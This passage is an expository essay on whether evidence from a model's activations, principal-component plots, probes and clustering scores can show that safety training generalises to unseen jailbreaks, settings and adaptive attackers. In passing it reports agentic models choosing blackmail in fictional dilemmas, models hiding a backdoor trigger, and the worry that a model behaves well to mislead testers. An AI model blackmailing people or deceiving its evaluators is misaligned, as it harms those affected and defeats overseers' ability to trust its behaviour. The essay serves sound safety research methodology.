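# Can evidence from inside a model show that a safety method generalises beyond its training data?

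## The claim, and the steps from activations to generalisation

A safety method is any training or editing meant to make an AI model safer. The usual evidence that one works is behavioural. Researchers send harmful requests to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and count how often it refuses. In many papers, they also present evidence from inside the model. They record the numbers the model computes while it reads a request, show that the safety method changed them, and treat the change as a reason to expect the method to work on requests unlike those in its training data. That inference takes several steps, and researchers can get most of them right and still reach a false conclusion.

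### Activations, probes and refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The work happens in a stack of layers. At every token position a layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines it with information from earlier positions, and passes a new vector up to the layer above. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the input as $a^{(0)} = x$ and each layer as a function of the one below:

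$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L$$

The last of these, $a^{(L)}$, is the output. A prompt affects the output only through these vectors, so in principle they hold the explanation of every refusal and every failure to refuse, but there are far too many to read. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A 200-token prompt produces 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers.

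Researchers reduce the number of activations to study by picking a layer and a position, often the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. They then summarise these activations with plots or probes. Each principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most after setting aside the earlier components, and two components can serve as the axes of a scatter plot. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from an activation. Researchers use plots and probes only to observe activations, whereas in a causal test they change an activation and measure what happens to the output.

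Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In safety training, those examples demonstrate or reward safe behaviour, most often refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

### Two examples of the claim

Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, applied a safety method called ARCF to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. ARCF puts a misleading conversation history in front of half the training prompts and keeps the safe or helpful answer as the target. To show its effect, they plotted final-layer activations on two principal components. In the original model, misleading histories moved the activations for harmful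 and benign prompts towards a shared region. After training, the two groups moved in parallel and stayed apart. They present this result under the heading "ARCF Restores Safety-Aligned Representations".

*SafeSteer* (2026) plots activations for 300 general-purpose prompts before and after safety training, and the two sets of points overlap almost entirely. The paper takes this overlap as a sign that safety training left general capabilities intact, whereas the previous paper treats a shift in activations as evidence in its method's favour. Either interpretation may be right, but the plots alone don't establish it.

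### Four targets of generalisation

"The method generalises" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest target is held-out prompts from the dataset that supplied the training prompts. The second is a new attack family, meaning jailbreaks that work in a way the training data did not include. The third is a new setting, such as when a model that had its safety training in conversation does agentic work, using tools and taking actions by itself. The last is an adaptive adversary, who studies the safety method and looks for ways past it.

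Zhou and colleagues measured the first two targets separately, so the gap between them is easy to see. The table gives the percentage of safe final answers from one of their models, DSQwen3-8B. They ran GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning procedure, with and without ARCF.

| | Attack type used in ARCF training | Held-out examples, same source | Unseen attacks: FORTRESS | Unseen attacks: H-CoT | Unseen attacks: Prefill |
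|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.0 | 91.2 | 36.4 | 6.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO alone | 88.8 | 99.3 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 89.4 |
| GRPO with ARCF | 97.5 | 99.4 | 74.8 | 40.0 | 96.8 |

The trained model scores 99.4% on held-out examples, but its scores on the three unseen benchmarks range from 96.8% down to 40.0%. The 40.0% could not have been predicted from the held-out score. It is also a rough figure, because every H-CoT score in the study is an even whole number, which suggests about 50 prompts. The method improved on the original model in every test, and by a wide margin on the unseen attacks.

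Settings can differ even more than attacks do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but when the model acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic first trained on scenarios built like the test dilemmas. With well-written responses, this cut the rate of misaligned behaviour on the test from 22% to about 3%, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. A dataset much less like the test, in which a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, achieved the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and did better on the broader assessment. So safety training can carry over to a new setting, but resemblance to the test was a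 poor guide to which data would generalise.

Other studies of agents had similar results. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), four models that had already gone through safety training behaved unsafely when they worked as agents. Further safety training in the agentic setting made them safer, and 84% of that gain remained after later training for helpfulness. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that learned from a safe teacher with models that learned from a teacher that ignored safety. Both kinds did about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks.

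*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Evaluators now tend to measure robustness to such attacks by the effort or cost of breaking a system. The UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for under $300. It found none for Claude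 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would need more than $14,000. FAR.AI adds that this is "not a certificate of safety", since the models had been shown to withstand only the attacks it ran.

Even within one target, it matters how far a case is from the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is barely outside the training data. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far outside it. Both count as "out-of-distribution", so the term is informative only alongside a statement of what differs from training and by how much.

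### Why look inside at all

It would be simpler to test behaviour and leave the activations alone. The trouble is how little a clean test result rules out. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from some collection and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 300 clean results is $(1-p)^{300}$. At 95% confidence the tester can reject any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5%. For a test of $n$ prompts the boundary lies where

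$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails on none of 300 prompts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/300, or 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and it applies unchanged to prompts.

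An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate is weak protection for a system with many users. A model that fails on one prompt in 200 will pass the 300-prompt test with no failures about 22% of the time. Someone who then sends it 500 prompts from the same collection has a 92% chance of hitting at least one failure. More seriously, the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. It doesn't cover a new attack family or agentic work. It also doesn't cover an adversary who adapts, because they search for prompts that fail instead of sampling from that distribution.

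Much of the case for internal evidence rests on the limits of behavioural testing. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that people can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and hopes that seeing a model's workings would let developers block jailbreaks systematically. His other reason is that good behaviour is poor evidence if the worry is that a model behaves well to mislead its testers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a similar premise behind much safety work with probes, namely that activations may contain safety-relevant structure that is easier to read than to bring out in behaviour.

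In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) broke down activations from Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million "features", directions that often match a recognisable concept such as security flaws in code. They wrote that interpretability might become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether models that look safe in training will be safe in use. For this to work, they added, "we need to know that our analysis will hold off-distribution." They were encouraged that features learned from text alone also responded to images, and that single features often responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it. They called these observations very preliminary and warned against inferring too much from them.

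The condition is demanding. Researchers fit a probe or a set of features to a sample of inputs. For the probe or features to be evidence of how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, they must also work on those inputs, which is a second generalisation problem.

### The inference in five steps

An argument from "safety training changed the activations" to "the safety training will work on inputs unlike its training data" has to establish five things.

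1. **The measured difference is real.** It should come back with fresh prompts and a repeated training run, and it should not be a product of the way researchers summarised the data. Zhou and colleagues took this step seriously: because a two-dimensional plot can mislead, they also compared activations layer by layer with a numerical measure of similarity.

2. **It concerns the property named.** Harmful prompts in a typical dataset differ from benign ones in more than harmfulness. They may be shorter or blunter, and they use different words. A difference in activations could follow any of these.

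3. **It affects what the model does.** If an activation predicts refusal, then refusal is, in the terms of Joshi and colleagues, decodable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer produces the refusal. Some earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the activation and the reply.

4. **It still does so on out-of-distribution inputs.** A causal test shows that changing the activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that such a test does not show that the effect "generalises to novel jailbreaks". *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) has a case where the internal signal weakens along with the behaviour. A harmfulness probe trained on plain text was nearly perfect on plain text. On transformed text with the same meaning, where the model's safety behaviour was also less robust,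 its AUC fell to about 80% even in the best layers. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, so 50% is guessing.)

5. **The safety training produced it, not some other feature of the fine-tuning.** *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) shows why this needs checking. Probes separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.946 to 0.976 in models with safety training, which looks like an achievement of that training until one sees the figures for the base models that never had any: 0.907 to 0.944.

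The table above is also relevant to the fifth step. On the attack type that ARCF trains against, safe final answers rose by 86.5 points, and GRPO alone accounted for about 78 of those points. On H-CoT, GRPO alone accounted for 14 of the 34 points gained, so ARCF probably added to the effect of GRPO there. The behavioural results include GRPO alone as a comparison, but the before-and-after plots compare only the fully trained model with the original, so ordinary GRPO training might account for some or all of the change they show.

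At the fourth step, internal evidence adds to the case for generalisation only if it supports a conclusion about inputs that nobody has tried. Where a team already has behavioural results on a new kind of input, those results show how the method performs there, and internal evidence isn't needed to confirm them.

The fifth step is the easiest to overlook, because an argument can fail there even when every other step succeeds. In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a model on 2,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal that explains the harm. Afterwards, harmful and benign prompts lie further apart along one direction in the activations. This separation recurs in five repeated runs and persists when the team matches the prompts for wording and length. When the team erases the direction, the refusals disappear. On a jailbreak family absent from the training data, the refusal rate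 has risen from 40% to 85%, and erasing the direction removes that gain too. The team attributes the improvement to the explanations.

But every training conversation and every test prompt also opened with the same line telling the model to be careful. A colleague fine-tunes a second copy of the model on 2,000 cooking questions that follow the same line, with no harmful requests, and gets the same gap and the same 85%. The first model had learned to give the opening line more weight. The first four findings are still true, but another developer who copies the explained refusals and leaves out the line will get none of the benefit.

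## What a principal-component plot shows and leaves out

To argue from a model's activations that a safety method generalises, researchers first need to show that safety training changed those activations. They usually support this claim with a scatter plot in which each dot is a prompt, the axes are the first two principal components, and colour marks the prompt as harmful or benign. If the colours overlap before training and separate afterwards, the change looks obvious. But each activation consists of thousands of numbers, and two axes can capture only a small part of that information. The axes are also chosen because the activations vary most along them, whether or not that variation relates to safety.

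### Where the axes come from

Suppose researchers record one activation for each of $n$ prompts, and each activation has $d$ numbers. They stack the activations as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, then centre it by subtracting the average activation from every row. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, write the centring as a matrix product, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones:

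$$\hat{X} = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right)X$$

The next step is the covariance matrix, a $d \times d$ table of how each pair of numbers varies together. The principal components are its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{n-1}\hat{X}^T\hat{X}, \qquad C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along $v_k$. The first component is therefore the direction of greatest variance, and the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. To place prompt $i$ on the plot, researchers project its centred activation $\hat{x}_i$ onto both directions, which gives the coordinates $\hat{x}_i \cdot v_1$ and $\hat{x}_i \cdot v_2$. They should also report the explained variance, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$, the share of the total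 variance along each axis.

Principal-component analysis does not use the labels "harmful" and "benign". Researchers colour the dots by label afterwards. A difference that matters for safety is therefore visible on the plot only if it is among the largest differences in the data.

The axes can also change from one analysis to the next. If $v_k$ is an eigenvector then so is $-v_k$, so two runs of the same analysis can produce mirror images. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate their axes by a large angle. Directions can therefore be compared between two plots only if both use the same axes.

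### A large difference on the third component

An invented example shows how much a plot can miss. Each activation consists of three independent numbers. The first depends on the prompt's topic and has a variance of 100, and the second depends on the prompt's length and has a variance of 25. The third depends on whether the prompt is harmful. It averages +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. If half the prompts are harmful, its variance is $1^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.04$.

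A threshold at zero on the harm coordinate lies five standard deviations from each class average, so it would misclassify about one prompt in 3.5 million if the values were normally distributed. But the first two principal components are topic and length, which together account for 99% of the variance, and harmful and benign prompts mix completely on those axes. A researcher could report the 99% in good faith and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

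Now suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the harm coordinate by 12 and leaves the other two alone.

| Coordinate | Variance before | Share before | Variance after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100 | 79.3% | 100 | 36.4% |
| Length | 25 | 19.8% | 25 | 9.1% |
| Harm | 1.04 | 0.8% | 149.76 | 54.5% |

Harm becomes the first component, and the single mixed cloud splits into two widely separated clusters. The prompts are exactly as easy to tell apart as before, because the class averages are now ±12 and the standard deviation is 2.4, which still puts the threshold five standard deviations from each average. Multiplying the harm coordinate by 4 would not have changed the plot, because its variance would have been 16.6 and it would still have come third. The coordinate has to be multiplied by about 4.9 to enter the plot.

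The size of a signal can matter. Later layers have fixed weights, so a signal 12 times as large may well affect them differently. But a later layer can also apply a large weight to a small signal. Variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses a direction, and a causal test is needed to find that out.

Something close to the invented example has happened in practice. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted harmful and benign prompts for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a small Google chat model, on two principal components. The groups overlapped, although the model clearly distinguished them, because it refused 92% of harmful instructions and none of the benign ones. With the third component added, a flat plane separated the groups. The researchers looked further because the overlap contradicted their theory that models of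 this size represent safety along a direction. Researchers whose plot fits their theory have less reason to check the third component.

In the same study, a modified model looks worse on the plot than the original but behaves at least as well. To make Llama 2 7B Chat resist attacks that edit activations, Teo and colleagues inserted a narrow layer and fine-tuned the result. Harmful and benign prompts had formed separate clusters on the first two components, but in the modified model they mixed. In the test, the modified model refused every harmful instruction, compared with 97% for the original, and neither model refused a benign one. The plot didn't show what the modified model used to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

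How much two components leave out varies with the data. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, the first 42 components of Qwen3-4B's final-layer activations held 64% of the variance, and it took 119 to reach 95%. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), the first two components held much more variance than any of the others. Reporting the explained variance lets readers distinguish these cases, although the 99% in the invented example shows that they can conclude little from a high figure.

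### When the overall geometry hardly moves

A measurement that uses every dimension can mislead too. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chopra (2026) used it in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* to compare activations before and after fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. In the safety run, which trained the model on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.980. Across all tasks and layers it never fell below 0.960. Taken alone, these values suggest that fine-tuning changed the model's internals little.

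Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. In the safety run, the similarity between the feature values before and after was only 0.707 at layer 22. In a run on logical inference, it was 0.557.

Neither number is the true amount of change. Chopra's sparse autoencoder came from the model before fine-tuning, and such dictionaries may describe a changed model poorly, so some of the drop may be a fault of the instrument. Features also switch on only above a threshold, which can turn a small shift into a large difference. On the other side, 0.980 is less reassuring than it sounds. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector a fifth as long as either of them:

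$$\frac{\lVert a-b \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-0.98)} = 0.2$$

Uncentred activations can all share a large common part. If they do, a change of that size may be bigger than the whole difference between harmful and benign prompts.

### Choices behind the picture

Before computing anything, researchers choose a layer, a token position, a set of prompts and a scale, and each choice can change what the plot appears to show.

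A principal-component plot can look very different from one layer to another. Teo and colleagues plotted prompts describing happy and unhappy events for four models. At the third layer, the two kinds of prompt overlapped completely in every model. At the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the two larger models but still overlapped in the two smaller ones.

The cleanest comparison of token positions comes from a second paper by the ARCF team, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade et al., 2026). It plots final-layer activations for 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts at two positions, just before the model begins its reasoning and just before it begins its answer. For DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-14B, the centres of the two groups were 8.5 units apart on the plot before the reasoning and 59.1 before the answer. For R1-Llama-8B, the distances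 were 18.6 and 49.6. The same model could therefore appear barely sensitive or very sensitive to harm, depending on which position a paper showed.

The prompt set determines which differences are large. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it behave differently. When the researchers included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger in the computation, the first two components separated triggered prompts from the rest. When they included 10, the components did not. The model was the same both times. The arithmetic behind this is simple: if a fraction $p$ of the prompts sits at a distance $D$ from the others, the gap contributes a variance of

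$$p(1-p)D^2$$

When the means of two groups of prompts are a distance $D$ apart, that separation contributes $0.25D^2$ to the variance if each group has half the prompts. If one group has only 1% of them, it contributes about $0.01D^2$, 25 times less, and other differences between the prompts determine the plot's axes.

How a visible separation should be interpreted also depends on which prompts are plotted. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a test using harmful prompts and cleaned copies that kept the structure but not the harmful meaning. If the activations reflected harm, the cleaned copies should have landed near the benign prompts, but in all three models they clustered with the harmful originals. Prompts from other datasets formed their own clusters. A plot of only harmful and benign prompts would have shown a separation, but not that it followed the form of the prompts.

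Papers mention scaling less than any other choice behind the plot. Some researchers first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that none dominates through size alone. This is often sensible, but it changes the plot. In the three-coordinate example, topic, length and harm would each have a variance of 1. No direction would then have more variance than another, and the axes would be whichever mixtures of the three happened to vary most in the sample.

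Most safety papers use the activation at the last token and last layer, which is reasonable because the model turns it into a next-token prediction by a single linear map. *HSF* (2024), which proposes a jailbreak filter based on activations, makes this point. In plots of this activation, safety-trained models separated harmful from benign queries far better than WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model without that training. The plots therefore differ between models as one would hope, which is probably the best simple argument for using them.

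The clusters may reflect only how the replies begin, because the activation at that position determines the first token of the reply. A model that refuses will begin many replies with "I'm sorry" and others with something like "Sure", and these two kinds of opening could produce two clusters. An uncensored model would open both kinds of reply in the same way and produce one cluster. If this explains most of the separation, the plot repeats the refusal count in another form and gives no more reason than the count did to expect refusals on unfamiliar prompts.

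### Curves from pure noise

Some plots show a path instead of a cloud of points. Researchers may plot a model at successive checkpoints in training, or its activations as a conversation gets longer, and connect the points in order. The resulting curve can look smooth even if the underlying process is not orderly.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what principal component analysis does to a random walk, in which every position is the previous one plus independent noise. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of variance on component $k$ approaches

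$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, even though the data has no structure except that each point is near the last. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the walk's position on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola. A simulation of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions produced curves that matched the formula very closely.

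This result was derived to help interpret plots of how a neural network's weights move during training. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the variances of the principal components looked like those of a random walk with a steady drift. The training was not random, but a smooth arc and a dominant first component were poor evidence that it wasn't.

The artefact arises in sequences, and a cloud of separate prompts has no order. For independent noise of equal size in every direction, the same analysis predicts nearly equal variance on all components. So if two components dominate a plot of 600 unrelated prompts, something in the prompts or the model is responsible. For a path, the obvious check is to compare it with a simulated random walk of the same length.

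### The ARCF plots

ARCF, a safety method that trains reasoning models on conversations with misleading earlier turns, is worth examining closely because it is backed by more internal evidence than most. Zhou and colleagues support their claim that ARCF "restores" safety-aligned representations with cosine similarities and probes as well as plots. The plots cover 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts.

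Arrows on the plots show harmful and benign prompts converging in the original models, more so with 16 misleading turns than with 4. After training, the arrows are closer to parallel. According to the captions, the arrows were "manually added for qualitative illustration", so their directions were judged by eye.

The quantity at issue is easy to write down. Let $g$ be the vector from the centre of the benign group to the centre of the harmful group, and let $s_B$ and $s_H$ be the average shifts that the misleading turns cause in each. The gap afterwards is

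$$g' = g + (s_H - s_B)$$

Equal shifts leave the gap unchanged, but parallel shifts of different lengths may not. Reporting all three vectors, computed in the full activation space, would provide better evidence than arrows on a projection.

The before and after plots probably don't share axes either. Zhou and colleagues used the same prompts throughout, but they describe applying the analysis separately to each pair of model and method and don't mention common axes. If each plot has its own axes, training could make the arrows look more parallel just by changing which two directions the plot displays, as the harm coordinate did in the invented example. Fitting the components once to the combined activations of both models would remove that possibility. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment* fitted one set of axes to all four groups it compared and reported the distances between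 their centres.

Parallel movement can also be interpreted in more than one way. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding* added safety reminders to harmful and harmless queries and found that both groups moved in similar directions. The groups became no easier to tell apart, even on other components, so the researchers concluded that the reminders did not work by helping the model recognise harm. They also sampled 20 replies to each query and marked on the plot the direction in which refusals became more likely. The queries usually moved partly in that direction, especially the harmful ones. The ARCF plots have no such mark, so a reader can't tell whether the groups ended up on the side where the model refuses.

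For DSQwen3-8B, the pattern on the plots did match whether the attack worked, on attacks that Zhou and colleagues had already tried. With 16 examples, the full version of the misleading turns led to unsafe answers 89% of the time, while two weaker versions did so less than 2% of the time. The plot for the full version shows convergence, and the plots for the weaker versions show roughly parallel shifts.

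#### Similarities and probes

The team paired benign prompts with harmful ones, 500 pairs for each model, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer. Putting 16 misleading turns before the harmful prompt raised the similarity in most layers of all four models, so the movement towards the benign prompts is not just a product of the projection. It is less clear that the misleading content caused the movement, because the team did not try a harmless history of the same length. They also measured only the original models, so the similarities support the account of the attack but do not show whether ARCF restored anything.

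The team trained probes for one model, DSQwen2-14B. For each layer, they fitted a logistic-regression classifier to 500 benign and 500 harmful prompts without misleading turns. They then froze each classifier and applied it to 200 new prompts, with and without those turns. Accuracy was nearly perfect without the turns. For the original model, adding them left accuracy on benign prompts close to 100% but reduced accuracy on harmful prompts to almost zero in most layers. Probes on 64 principal components gave the same pattern.

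Zhou and colleagues infer that the attack shifts harmful prompts selectively and destroys the separation, but an equal shift in both groups could also explain their numbers. Suppose the probe gives harmful prompts an average score of +5 and benign prompts −5, and labels anything above a fixed threshold of zero as harmful. If the misleading turns lower every score by 8, the averages become −3 and −13. The probe now labels everything benign, getting every benign prompt right and every harmful one wrong, even though the groups are still 10 points apart and the separation is intact. Computing the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would distinguish the two explanations.

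The results after ARCF are better evidence. Accuracy on benign prompts stayed near 100%, and accuracy on harmful ones rose above one half in many middle and later layers. Both can be true only if the scores separate the groups. The recovery was incomplete. Accuracy was low in early layers, and results were unstable with 16 misleading turns. The appendix accordingly says that ARCF "partially restores" the separation, but the heading in the main text omits "partially".

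The behaviour recovered much more fully than the probe did. With 16 misleading turns, DSQwen2-14B gave safe answers 99.75% of the time after training, so its safe answers can't depend much on whether that probe still classifies a harmful prompt correctly. One possible reason is that the probe uses the activation from before the model starts to reason, and the model may detect the harm later.

#### The plots beside the behaviour

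All of this evidence concerns the one type of attack that ARCF trains against. The table gives the percentage of safe final answers from two models trained with GRPO, the ordinary reinforcement learning method, with and without ARCF.

| Test | DSQwen2-14B, GRPO alone | DSQwen2-14B, with ARCF | DSLLaMA3-8B, GRPO alone | DSLLaMA3-8B, with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading earlier turns (trained attack) | 19.5 | 99.75 | 86.0 | 99.25 |
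| FORTRESS (unseen) | 75.2 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 |
| H-CoT (unseen) | 26.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| Prefill (unseen) | 90.6 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 92.4 |

The first row shows a strong result for DSQwen2-14B. GRPO alone left the model almost defenceless, and ARCF nearly eliminated the problem. The share of benign prompts the model answered when earlier turns contained needless refusals also rose, from 62.2% to 86.8%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

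On unseen attacks the effect is small and uneven. The 80-point gain for DSQwen2-14B shrinks to 4.6 points on FORTRESS, and DSLLaMA3-8B loses 4.8 points. The FORTRESS scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 prompts, so each change amounts to about two dozen answers and could be partly noise. The drop doesn't establish that ARCF made DSLLaMA3-8B less safe on unfamiliar attacks, but the FORTRESS row shows no improvement comparable to the one in the first row.

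Nobody could have predicted this from the plots, because they contain no FORTRESS, H-CoT or Prefill prompts. They would look the same whether ARCF helped or did harm on those attacks. They also don't settle how the model will respond to a new kind of jailbreak.

### Scoring the clusters directly

Many of these objections apply to the plot itself, and one could reply that researchers should measure the activations without plotting them. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for this in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*. They want to score how well a model's activations separate safe from unsafe inputs, using all the dimensions and many layers. They worry that a model may fake good behaviour in tests, and add that behavioural scores depend on the wording of a prompt and on chance in sampling the reply.

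To compute the index, they first combine the activations from all layers into one vector for each example. The weights in this average come from a short training run that pushes safe and unsafe examples apart while the model itself stays fixed. They then use two standard measures of clustering, the Xie–Beni index (XBI), which is low for tight and distant clusters, and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI), which is high for them:

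$$\text{AQI} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\text{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{CHI}$$

By default $\lambda$ is 0.5. Borah and colleagues describe the first measure as capturing local compactness and the second as capturing global separation. For two classes of equal size, though, they turn out to be the same quantity. Let $D$ be the distance between the class centres and $S$ the average squared distance of an example from its own centre. Then

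$$\frac{1}{\text{XBI}} = \frac{D^2}{S}, \qquad \text{CHI} = \frac{n-2}{4}\cdot\frac{D^2}{S}$$

So with a balanced test set the index is $D^2/S$ times a constant, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

This ratio has the same weakness as the plot. In the three-coordinate example, $D^2/S$ is $4/125.04$, or 0.032. After the harm coordinate grows twelvefold, it is $576/130.76$, or 4.4. The ratio rises by a factor of nearly 140, although the classes are exactly as easy to tell apart as before. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to harm. If fine-tuning instead halved the variance due to topic, the ratio would rise by two thirds.

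The safe and unsafe test prompts also differ in subject. The safe ones are mostly general-knowledge questions, such as who discovered penicillin, and the unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests. A model that sorted prompts by subject would score well even if it had no representation of harm. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may reflect topic or vocabulary, and that a model may look well aligned on familiar prompts but fail on adversarial or multilingual ones. They present the index as a complement to behavioural tests.

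Their results are still worth taking seriously, because the index agrees closely with a behavioural score from a GPT-4 judge. In four conditions, all based on Llama 2 7B Chat, the index was 0.85, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.40, and the judge's score was 0.82, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42. The index evidently measures something related to behaviour on this kind of prompt.

The index takes more work than the judge, so it is only worth using if it is right where the two differ. They differ when replies are made more random by raising the sampling temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the judge's score dropped from 0.82 to 0.42, while the index barely moved, from 0.84 to 0.81. Borah and colleagues count this as robustness, but users receive the sampled replies, and those were worse at the higher temperature.

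The most interesting disagreement between the judge's score and the index came after further fine-tuning on ordinary conversations with no safety content. The judge's score hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, while the index fell from 0.85 to 0.68. Borah and colleagues describe this as detecting drift before the outputs degrade. They may be right, but it is equally possible that conversational training spread the activations out without weakening refusals. They measured two checkpoints, and the outputs had not become noticeably worse at either. To show that the fall was a warning, they would have needed to keep training until the model failed, or find unfamiliar prompts on which it already did.

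## What a successful probe has detected

A probe, unlike a principal-component plot, is fitted to the prompts' labels, so it will usually find a difference between harmful and benign prompts if one exists. But it can score well by using length, wording or format instead of harm. Those differences may be missing from unfamiliar requests, so the probe can support a claim about such requests only if it detects harm itself.

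### How researchers fit a probe

The commonest probe is logistic regression. It gives each number in an activation $a$ a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction in activation space, and the offset $b$ sets the threshold. With $y_i = 1$ for harmful prompts and $y_i = 0$ for benign ones, researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

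$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second discourages large weights.

A simpler method skips the optimisation and takes the vector from the average benign activation to the average harmful one:

$$w = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

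Logistic regression and difference in means can give very different results. In the invented example with three coordinates, topic had a variance of 100, length had a variance of 25, and harm was ±1 with very little noise. With 50 prompts in each class, the average topics of the two classes typically differ by about 2 by chance, which is as large as the real difference in harm. A typical difference-in-means direction is then (2, 1, 2). Because topic varies so much more than harm, that direction ranks a new harmful prompt above a new benign one only about 55% of the time. Even with 5,000 prompts per class, the figure is about 91%. Logistic regression would do far better on the same data, since only the harm coordinate separates the classes. The difference in means is still useful because it estimates how far apart the two groups lie, and researchers often choose it for editing activations.

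### Why a perfect fit to the training data means little

A linear probe on activations with $d$ numbers can fit any labelling whatsoever of $d+1$ points in general position. The proof is short. Write the labels as +1 and −1 and ask for weights that reproduce them exactly:

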